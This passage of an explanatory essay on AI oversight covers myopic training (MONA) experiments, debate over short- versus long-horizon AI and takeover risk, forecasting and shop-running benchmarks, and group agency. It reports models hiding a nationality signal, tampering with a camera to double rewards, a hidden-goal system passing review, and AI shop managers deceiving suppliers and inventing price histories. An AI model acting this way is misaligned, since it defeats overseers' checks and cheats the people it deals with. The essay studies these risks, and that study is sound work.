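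This result is harder to interpret because the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake in one experiment. The model earned points for mentioning nationality, yet ordinary training still taught it to use the disguise. The researchers suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality anyway. Since the score apparently made little difference, the loan setting is weak evidence that an overseer's score can guide the first step, but it is still good evidence that cutting the link between two steps stops the model from coordinating them.

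The camera setting, a toy world with longer tasks, had a 4-by-4 grid, two blocks, a hole and a camera. A simple software agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The camera ended the round when it detected a block going in, so the agent was supposed to earn the reward once, but it could earn it twice by interfering with the camera. The researchers calculated the best behaviour for horizons from one step, which is MONA, up to the full 50-step task. The one-step agent did the intended job, while agents with longer horizons interfered with the camera.

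Here the researchers also worsened the overseer's foresight by calculating perfect approval from an agent that behaves as intended, then adding random errors. As the errors grew, the one-step agent did the job less reliably, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, they could still find a horizon long enough for the job but too short for the hack. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so bad foresight can be less safe than none.

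When the researchers made the camera harder to block, agents could look further ahead before they found the hack. Developers of a real system can't take full advantage of this, because they don't know how many steps its easiest hack takes and have to use a low estimate.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. It is still unknown whether MONA would prevent collusion among the many tools in an organization such as Drexler's open agency.

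### What happens when approval depends on results

An overseer who is unsure about a step may want to let the task run and judge the step by the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with loan applications. After the model rewrote an application, a frozen model, which training no longer changed, made the decision. The researchers used the score of that decision as approval for the rewriting. Training was still myopic, since the rewriting model got no credit for its own later decisions, but it quickly learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model in disguised form.

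The approval for the first step had depended on the later result, which myopic training was supposed to prevent. This also cast doubt on the original experiment, because if a model with no special training could pick up the disguised signal, the hack might never have needed two coordinated steps. The researchers checked and found that ordinary training first taught a hack that needed little coordination, then one that earned more reward and did need it.

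The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on whether it looks good beforehand. The agency's statistician can use what she knows from decades of other trials to score a draft protocol, but she can't wait for that protocol's own trial to finish before scoring it. Bengio and colleagues have a similar purpose for their rule that developers must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

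Farquhar and colleagues rank the intermediate cases roughly from safest to least safe. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out. A less cautious overseer instead predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues, without watching what it does next. The main experiments used this approach, which the researchers expect will often be the right one.

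The overseer might also pass the question to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In the loan setting, however, traders might spot the disguised nationality and bet on a high score without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve of the hack without understanding it. Finishing the task in a simulator and using the resulting score is riskier still, particularly if the AI does the finishing. The riskiest option is to run the whole task in the real world and score every step by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again. Riskier options tend to raise measured performance, so firms have a reason to drift toward them.

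### Training a substitute for the overseer

In the camera setting, the researchers could calculate perfect approval because they already knew the right behaviour. A real overseer doesn't know it, and people can't score millions of steps by hand, so developers would probably train a model to predict approval. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

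Heath first checked the data that the DeepMind team had released from runs with a neural network. In those runs, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it isn't an independent repeat of the training.

Heath then trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time.

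Heath notes that an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from a single seed. With longer training, the agent might learn the job or rediscover the hack. So far, the experiment shows how much MONA's success in the camera setting depended on an excellent overseer.

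### Investments that a short horizon can't see

An overseer's foresight matters most when the best step produces nothing by itself. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies this problem in software that chooses scientific experiments. Such software often picks the experiment that should yield the most information for its cost, either immediately or within a fixed number of steps.

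Suppose the health agency wants to know whether a vaccine stops people from passing on a virus. A cheap blood test gives a little evidence each time. A high-security laboratory could settle the question, but the agency would first have to put up a building, then get a licence, then train staff. A planner that looks only two steps ahead counts the cost of the building but not the evidence the laboratory would later produce, and rates the building the same as wasted money. The blood test always scores higher, so the planner keeps ordering it.

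A longer horizon would solve this case. But Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed horizon and any multiple, there is a case with a longer chain of preparations in which the planner uses more than that multiple of the minimum resources needed. In their simulation, a planner had to find out how part of a hidden circuit worked. The useful measurement required building two tools in sequence, each using 3 units of a 30-unit budget. The planner that maximised immediate information failed in all 100 simulated worlds and never built a tool. A planner that also counted the resources needed to reach the goal through new tools succeeded in all 100, using 9.2 units on average. When Hassoon and Dredze varied the horizon and the length of the tool chain, the fixed-horizon planner succeeded only if the chain was shorter than its horizon.

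The gap disappeared when the planner could measure the target easily without tools. Hassoon and Dredze designed these cases to expose the weakness, and they make no claim about how common long chains of preparation are in real science. They didn't study MONA, and their theorem doesn't apply to planners with a separate term for long-run value.

The overseer's approval can serve as that term. The laboratory brings no immediate reward, so a system trained with MONA would propose it only if the overseer's approval exceeded the combined reward and approval for another blood test. She would have to know, or at least suspect, what the laboratory would make possible. Hassoon and Dredze's successful planner depended on the same knowledge, which they supplied as a full list of which tools unlock which measurements. In an agency that uses MONA, people would be largely responsible for recognising such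 investments.

### Limits of the method

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding setting, the model could still have written a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. Similarly, an assistant can flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect such hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and they recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. For the health agency, a whole protocol may be too large, while a sample-size calculation may be about right. Smaller steps require people to make more judgments, and with a far more capable system, even a short step could do serious harm before anyone judges it.

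The method also gives up good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would have given it little approval, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go, missing such a move is a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the score is only a rough stand-in for what people want, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling move with a high score is brilliant or a hack.

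Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 to monitor existing systems more closely rather than use MONA on them. They intended MONA for much more capable systems. But they also warned that a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to satisfy a monitor can learn to hide its bad behaviour from it.

Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either. A short-sighted system could take the first half of a hack by chance because that half scores well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a system that searches for hacks. They are more cautious about goals that come from other sources, since a model that developers have given a lasting "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training, partly because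 a system might learn to pursue its own objectives while working on a task. Carlsmith's protocol-writing system with a hidden long-term goal could receive full approval every night, in which case MONA would not correct it.

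## Can people with short-horizon AI keep up with an AI that plans for years?

A health agency that trains its tools with MONA gives up strategies its overseers can't follow, the kind illustrated by AlphaGo's Move 37. A rival that lets one AI system plan for years could use them. If these strategies are very valuable, the rival will keep winning until the agency copies it or becomes irrelevant. Barak and Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that such strategies are worth much less than people fear.

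### The two firms

Barak and Edelman think that by the time a powerful long-term AI exists, people will have powerful short-term AI too. So they think stories about losing control of AI, which usually set a machine against people as they are today, describe the wrong contest. They imagine two firms instead. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. In the other, AI does every job, including the chief executive's.

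In the human-led firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand the reason and check later whether market share rose. In the all-AI firm, the strategy has no short explanation. It resembles a chess program's decision to sacrifice its queen. The justification is an enormous tree of moves with a good answer to every possible reply, and the sacrifice pays off only if the program sticks to the plan. A company's board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this, since people already disagree about how good human chief executives are.

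In their account, people lose control only if two hypotheses are both true:

1. Someone builds a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful, so a company or country that uses only short-term AI is at a severe disadvantage.

They grant the first hypothesis for the sake of argument and dispute the second. If the second is false, a long-term AI might exist and behave badly, but it would face opponents about as strong as itself.

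The history of chess counts against Barak and Edelman's argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. But they concede in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, presumably because the human would add nothing. Their argument therefore holds only if running a company or country is quite different from playing chess.

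### Why foresight might stop paying

Barak and Edelman make six claims against the second hypothesis. The most important is that greater intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer, because the outcome depends more on things that nobody could know. A sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple rule of thumb over short horizons, but the advantage shrinks until both do equally badly. Elaborate weather simulations, for example, are worth running for forecasts of days to weeks. An AI might predict next month's hospital admissions far better than any official, yet have little idea which virus will cause a pandemic in eight years.

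The other claims concern how developers build AI. If performance depends mostly on data and computing power, a system can't improve itself without limit just by rewriting its own code. Developers may also be able to extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system. People can often check answers they could never have found, much as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics but couldn't have discovered it.

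Training a long-term planner is also difficult. Suppose a system earns a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end (0.95¹⁰), but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do (0.95¹⁰⁰), so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next fragment of text. They estimate that an average worker takes in about two million such fragments a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion, or 500,000 years' worth (they write five million, apparently by mistake). They therefore expect a system to learn most of what it knows before it starts work.

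Their last claim is that short-term training will reliably produce a particular long-term goal only if that goal is linked to a high training score. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Carlsmith's argument about hidden goals suggests that many different long-term goals could give a system a reason to score well.

### What chief executives' test scores show

Barak and Edelman support the claim about foresight with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, a man 0.85 standard deviations above the mean scores higher than about 80% of the others, and a man 1.2 standard deviations above it scores higher than about 88%.

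| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. If processing information quickly were what mattered most in leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

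A researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that this was the weakest part of the essay. Chief executives need long experience and several mental abilities that are only modestly correlated, and firms don't choose them perfectly. A firm that looks for many qualities will usually hire someone good at all of them rather than the person who scores highest on any one, even if each quality matters a great deal. The researcher also took chief executives' high pay as a sign that their ability has a large effect.

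The table gives some support to the critic's view, because scores rise with firm size. It also can't show how well a mind far outside the human range would plan, so it is weak evidence for the claim about foresight.

The researcher was also sceptical about extracting short-term parts from long-term systems. Barak and Edelman had pointed out that AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, another chess program, but borrowing an idea is very different from removing a long-term goal and keeping the ability. Both sides came to agree that extraction is an open problem. This problem matters less if developers give their systems only short-term goals from the start, which is the aim of MONA.

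### Gaining power without foresight

Another reply to the essay accepted that the distant future is hard to predict but argued that this doesn't make a long-term AI safe. An AI that can't predict the next ten years can still gather money and computing power, which Bostrom argued help with almost any goal. This needs no elaborate plan, and it might attract little attention because many ordinary companies do the same. Once the AI had enough, it might be able to take control with a fairly simple plan, even if it was worse than a person at long-term planning.

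An ambitious company with short-horizon AI could also plan for years. If so, an AI's ability to do this doesn't show that it has an advantage, and the laws and rivals that restrain companies might restrain the AI too. This argument is reasonable if the company and the AI start with similar resources, but less convincing if AI systems already do most of the work and control most of the money.

People would also need to defend themselves. Barak and Edelman hope that short-term AI will help people write provably secure software and monitor other AI systems. The alignment researcher agreed that defenders could plausibly win in computer security even against a much more capable attacker, but thought other kinds of attack would be harder to block. If AI is much better than people at short tasks, people will depend on it to contain other AI. The defending AI may join the attackers if the usual training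 methods produce systems that don't care about people.

People could have AI systems look for faults in each other's work. The researcher compared this to asking people who know nothing about software to settle arguments among senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. One response is to use simple measures. If an AI engineer promises that new code will make a website load faster, a manager can time the website without understanding the code. But the health agency has no such simple measure of pandemic readiness, so it would have to trust the AI's arguments more.

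The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The researcher agreed that AI's relative strength would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, and thought that deliberately building narrow systems could delay the point at which failures become fatal, perhaps significantly but not indefinitely.

### AI forecasters catch up

Forecasting tournaments are a way to test the claim about foresight. Entrants give probabilities for future events, such as a change in the oil price or a new law, and the organizers score the forecasts once the results are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could pass the platform's professional forecasters by mid-2027.

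The gap between AI and professional human forecasters was already closing. In a tournament held from January to April, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI forecasters with ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team finished 1.25 points per question behind, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the newer result ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so it doesn't establish which team was better. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI entrant.

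In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the developer of the winning AI spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

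The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Even so, the results weaken the 2022 argument. Many of the questions concerned politics and economics, where many people affect the outcome, and AI went from clearly behind the professionals to roughly level with them in about a year. Forecasting skill also still matters beyond a few weeks. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

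The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, though, and good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over years. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, believes people are still better at forecasting over those longer periods. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) offers limited support for this. It compared AI with human experts on European economic data, and the AI was almost never more accurate on long-term inflation. The comparison counts how often each side was closer, not by how much, so the AI may have lost by small margins. Newer models may also do better.

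There are also reasons to expect AI to do better relative to people over longer horizons. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that strategy often depends on combining many weak signals, and that human judgement is noisy, meaning the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. AI may reduce this noise but introduce errors that it repeats every time, so whether it improves accuracy depends on the setting. Even if the future can't be predicted well, then, people may fall much further short of the best possible predictions than Barak and Edelman assume.

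### From forecasting to planning

A planner has to predict what will happen if it acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes tests from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions.

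Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose countries that stockpile masks have more deaths from disease the following year. They may have bought the masks because an outbreak had already started, so the forecast doesn't show that the masks did any harm. To test whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Astral Codex Ten adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which a plan for competing with AI especially needs to forecast correctly.

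An AI doesn't need long-term goals to make good forecasts, because estimating the probability of an event is a bounded task. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation.

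The human-led firm in the thought experiment can therefore use much the same foresight as its rival. This helps Barak and Edelman's case, though they didn't emphasise it, because their second hypothesis can be false even if superior foresight is very valuable, as long as short-term tools can supply it. The all-AI firm would still have an advantage when speed matters, because it could act on a forecast without waiting for a person to read it.

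### AI in charge of a shop

Tests of AI as a manager have gone much worse. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-testing startup Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, trying to end with as much money as possible. It has to set prices, order stock and deal with dishonest suppliers. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best result, an average of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result, but that figure doesn't come from a trial with people.

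Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. All three models deceived suppliers, which gives boards good reason not to trust an AI manager blindly. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put the AI model Claude in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's office, where it had to deal with real customers and staff. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says the first phase was unprofitable because mistakes accumulated and customers could exploit Claude's discounts. The second phase went better, but the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody knows which change helped.

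Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026, with an AI agent called Luna as manager. Luna received $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. After five months, just over $60,000 remained and the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended firing them only after the lab prompted it to search its memory for the policy, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

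No human manager ran the same shop for comparison. A competent one would probably have remembered the attendance policy, but might also have struggled to make a profit, because the rent came to $37,500 over five months.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later test without any human help. Andon Labs gave each of three newer models five businesses to run, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business selling funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. Many sound new businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so these results are weak evidence about planning over a year.

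These results fit Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive, but they don't support the reason behind it. Luna failed because it forgot a rule and overpriced a book, not because the world was too chaotic to predict. Better memory and training may fix such faults, and the human-led firm would then lose much of its present advantage.

### Learning from long tasks

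The claim about training depends heavily on how often a system reaches a dead end. If the chance is 5% per step, about 0.6% of hundred-step attempts reach the end. If it is 0.1%, about 90% do, as do 37% of thousand-step attempts. A model already trained on a large amount of text should make far fewer hopeless moves than one that starts from nothing. Developers can also reward progress along the way. Andon Labs notes that coding agents can now work alone for hours, although its benchmark can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning on long tasks from other improvements.

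Barak and Edelman also argued that developers can return a game to an earlier position and try another move, but can't do this with the real world. Forecasting companies have partly solved this problem. They give an AI only the information available on some past date, compare its forecast with what happened, then erase its memory and try again with different instructions. This can teach it to forecast, but it can't show what would have happened if the health agency had chosen a different vaccine. A simulation can show that only as well as its designers understood the real situation. For coding and simulated business, the obstacle is therefore much smaller than it looked in 2022, but trying a ten-year health plan once still takes ten years.

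### How long people could hold out

Today, a human-led organization with good AI tools would probably beat an all-AI rival at work that involves staff, customers and changing circumstances. Its position is weaker where decisions are fast, frequent and easy to score. Veniamin Veselovsky, who co-founded the AI forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI would soon dominate consumer prediction markets. Human partners may become unnecessary there, as they did in chess. National health planning should be among the later fields where this happens, because its results arrive slowly and each situation is different.

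The evidence doesn't show when the agency's people might lose their advantage over an AI manager. But the 20-point forecasting gap nearly closed in about a year, so the agency shouldn't assume that the advantage will last through its ten-year plan. The advantage could also end early if the agency can't trust the AI that protects it, even if its people still plan better than any machine.

Starting resources could matter as much as skill. An AI with $1,000 and a website is far from able to threaten a health ministry. If a rival government puts the same AI in charge of its own health ministry, the AI starts with laboratories, a budget and legal authority, so it doesn't need years of good planning to acquire them.

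## Is the organization of people and tools itself an ambitious agent?

If a health ministry's leaders have a ten-year goal and its AI tools supply the foresight and labour, the ministry might behave much like an AI with a long-term goal, even though none of its tools has one. This is easier to judge if we treat the directing institution and its AI tools as one decision-making system, a *hybrid organization*. The most precise argument that such an organization is an ambitious agent is mathematical.

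### Planning one step at a time

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman studied decisions that come in a series, such as when to replace a factory's machinery or how to schedule patients at a clinic. There are soon too many possible sequences of decisions to list them all and pick the best. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) pointed out that a planner needs only a rule that gives the best decision for whatever situation it is in. Under his *principle of optimality*, the decisions that follow the first one in an optimal plan must be the best ones for the situation it produced.

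*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the modern equation:

v\*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γv\*(s′)]

Here s is the present state, and v\*(s) is its optimal value, the most reward any plan could earn from that state onward, on average and after discounting. The action is a, the immediate reward is r, and the next state is s′. As in the formulas for MONA, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over possible outcomes. The term maxₐ means choosing the action a that makes the expression after it as large as possible.

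The right-hand side covers only one step. If somebody supplies the correct v\* for every state that could come next, a chooser that compares only r + γv\*(s′) does as well as a perfect long-term planner. Computer scientists call such a chooser *greedy*.

Suppose that each year the health agency can either run blood tests, worth 1 point that year, or take the next step toward a high-security laboratory. Constructing it takes one year and training the staff takes another, and neither step earns points. The working laboratory then earns 5 points every year. With γ at 0.9, the optimal values are as follows.

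| State | Optimal value | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| No building | 40.5 | Put up the building |
| Building with untrained staff | 45 | Train the staff |
| Working laboratory | 50 | Run the laboratory |

In the first state, a greedy tool compares the building, at 0 + 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, with blood tests, at 1 + 0.9 × 40.5 = 37.45, so it recommends the building without working out how to train anyone or what the laboratory would do. A tool with no valuation compares 0 with 1 and orders blood tests every year, for a total value of 10. MONA's approval term serves the same purpose as the valuation.

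The tool's objective in this example covers only the current year, but the agency ends up with a laboratory that only a long-range planner would have built. The long-term ambition comes from the valuation, which also illustrates Bostrom's point about resources. Because v\* counts everything the agency could go on to do from a given state, states with more money, equipment or influence will usually have a high value. An empty building, for example, is valued at 45 even though it protects nobody. If the valuation also gave a high number to having the finance minister indebted to the agency, the tool would propose steps toward that, even though it has no independent goal of gaining influence.

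A greedy chooser follows a bad valuation as closely as a good one. In *A couple of (hopefully) clarifying remarks*, a note for their students, Kearns and Saul imagine an arbitrary valuation that rates everything to the left highly and everything to the right poorly. The greedy chooser goes left, but there is no reason to expect the rewards there to match the ratings.

### When the valuation is only an estimate

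Nobody can calculate v\* for a country. Sutton and Barto list three assumptions behind an exact solution that are rarely true in practice: someone knows accurately how the environment works, has enough computing power, and can describe the present state so fully that knowing the past adds nothing. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that calculating v\* for it would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years.

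The institution therefore has to use an estimate. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that small errors in the estimate can't make a greedy chooser arbitrarily bad. If the estimate for every state is within ε of the true value, the chooser loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This limit is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as the institution gives more weight to the distant future.

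In the laboratory example, suppose officials overrate the state with no building by 1.7 points and underrate the building with untrained staff by 1.7, errors of about 4%. The building now scores 0.9 × 43.3 = 38.97, and blood tests score 1 + 0.9 × 42.2 = 38.98, so the tool orders blood tests. The same comparison recurs every year, so the agency never builds the laboratory and gets 10 instead of 40.5. This loss of 30.5 is close to 30.6, the maximum loss under the bound.

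Errors often do much less harm than this. In a small problem about replacing an engine in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the estimate is off by up to 4.0 and the bound on the loss is 72.1, but the actual loss is 2.3.

The tool can also make up for a poor valuation by looking further ahead. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) argues that planning several steps ahead is more robust to such errors than acting greedily. Under the version of the bound in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a planner that looks H steps ahead, forecasts perfectly and finds the best plan loses at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ). With γ at 0.9, that is about 1.07ε for ten steps, compared with 18ε for one. Even a tool that compared two-year plans would have chosen the laboratory despite the officials' errors. A longer horizon isn't always better, because mistakes in the tool's forecasts add up as it looks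 further ahead. But an institution that doubts its valuation has a reason to let its tools plan further.

A poor valuation makes the organization a worse planner without making it less ambitious, but having several valuations at once could make it less of an agent. Suppose the vaccine division rates the laboratory at 45, while the hospital division, which wants the money for beds, rates it at 20. Each division's tools will recommend steps that undo the other's, and the agency may not pursue anything for long. The equation assumes a single valuation for every choice, and whether an organization has one depends on how its people make decisions together.

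### When an organization counts as an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs, states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there meets all three. A *group agent* is an organization that, as a whole, meets these conditions over time. List's examples include firms, courts, universities and states.

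The health agency has outbreak reports, a ten-year plan and the power to spend money and give orders. AI tools can produce most of the reports and carry out many of the orders, while people write the plan. The health agency can meet all three conditions even if no single part of it does. Agents in nature came about in a similar way. Chai and Railton note that agency could evolve from parts that were not agents. They also note that a single nerve cell, which responds to stimuli in a fixed set of ways, has very little agency.

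List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without giving it goals, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states, as when they model the Cold War as a game between two players. On this view, "the agency wants a vaccine" can be more than shorthand for what its managers want. The test excludes many groups. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians on a street doesn't help explain what they do, and when workers strike together, List still locates the agency in each worker. A group can be an agent even when its members disagree bitterly about its direction, as long as treating it as one remains the best way to explain what it does.

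List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, one that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. A hybrid organization would run on both. Philosophers have started to discuss this mixed case. David Storrs-Fox gave the opening talk at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 workshop at the University of Oxford, on whether a group agent made up of people and AI can be blameworthy.

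Not everyone agrees that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List's approach with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronize their intentions. The dispute matters a great deal for blame but less for safety. If ten thousand synchronized individuals spend ten years acquiring laboratories and resisting budget cuts, outsiders have to deal with the same behaviour whether or not the group is itself an agent.

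### A board that overrules its own members

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why an organization's decisions may not follow the views of most of its members, using a problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. Outsiders therefore can't always predict an organization's decisions by asking its members.

Suppose an AI lab has a board of three. The members have agreed to accelerate development if and only if a rival is close and acceleration is safe.

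| | Is a rival close? | Is acceleration safe? | Accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it accelerates, although two of its three members oppose this. If it votes directly on acceleration, it doesn't accelerate. If it votes on all three questions, it contradicts itself, even though every member is consistent. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. A group that adopts the majority view on every question risks being irrational, so to stay rational it sometimes has to overrule most of its members.

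The split between votes on the conditions and votes on the plan can be worse when there are more conditions. In one example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each of three conditions wins two votes to one, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice because each rejects one condition. If ten assessors each reject a different one of ten conditions, every condition passes by nine votes to one and nobody supports the plan.

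List and Pettit also proved that any procedure sharing certain basic features with majority voting can produce inconsistent results. To be reliably consistent, a group generally can't base its view on each question only on its members' views on that question. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, List and Pettit's 2011 book argues that real groups in this position act as an agent would, by protecting the group's rationality.

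This matters for Drexler's open agency, which splits large decisions into bounded tasks. One team and its tools estimate how close the rival is, another team tests for safety, and someone combines the results. This amounts to deciding by conditions, so the division of labour meant to keep people in control makes it easier for the organization to do something few of them would have chosen.

Old decisions can bind a group in the same way. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, it has to accept the cuts or go back on an earlier promise. People often live with such contradictions for a while because they forget them or prefer to ignore them. An AI tool that checked every new plan against the full record would probably enforce consistency more strictly.

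None of this makes an organization ambitious, though. If the board had needed two conditions for a *pause* in development, the same pattern of votes would have produced a pause that most members opposed. The board can also easily catch the problem by voting on the final decision as well. If the members reject it, they can ask which condition they got wrong, as List and Pettit allow. The extra vote is well worth the time for a decision as serious as accelerating.

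### Can well-behaved parts defend a goal?

Drexler expects that leaders can change an open agency's goal just by writing a new request. A critic replied that the properties of a whole can differ from those of its parts. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. A company can also behave badly even when the people in it are good.

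Suppose new leaders take over the health agency in its sixth year and want to move money from vaccine factories to clean water. The finance tool correctly reports that stopping construction would waste £400 million. The planning model is instructed to respect signed contracts, so it schedules the change for the ninth year. The AI critics find dozens of faults in the new water plan but few in the vaccine plan, because earlier teams spent five years correcting it. The vaccine staff, who would lose their jobs, explain in good faith why their work matters. Each of these responses is reasonable, but together they lead the agency to go ahead with the factories.

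The critic gave examples but did not measure how often this happens. The critic asked for studies of particular designs instead of general claims in either direction, and also suggested that some resistance might be desirable. People deliberately make constitutions hard to amend, and a health agency that dropped its ten-year plan whenever it got bad press would achieve little.

In companies and governments, much of the resistance to changing direction comes from people with salaries, careers and convictions to protect, which a tool without aims of its own doesn't have. If the agency replaced its vaccine staff with tools, its leaders might find it easier to change direction. They would still have to deal with the contracts, the stored data and the standards that the AI critics apply, but they could rewrite many of these once they knew about them. Replacing the staff would also make it easier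 for bad leaders to take the agency wherever they liked.

### How it differs from a single AI agent

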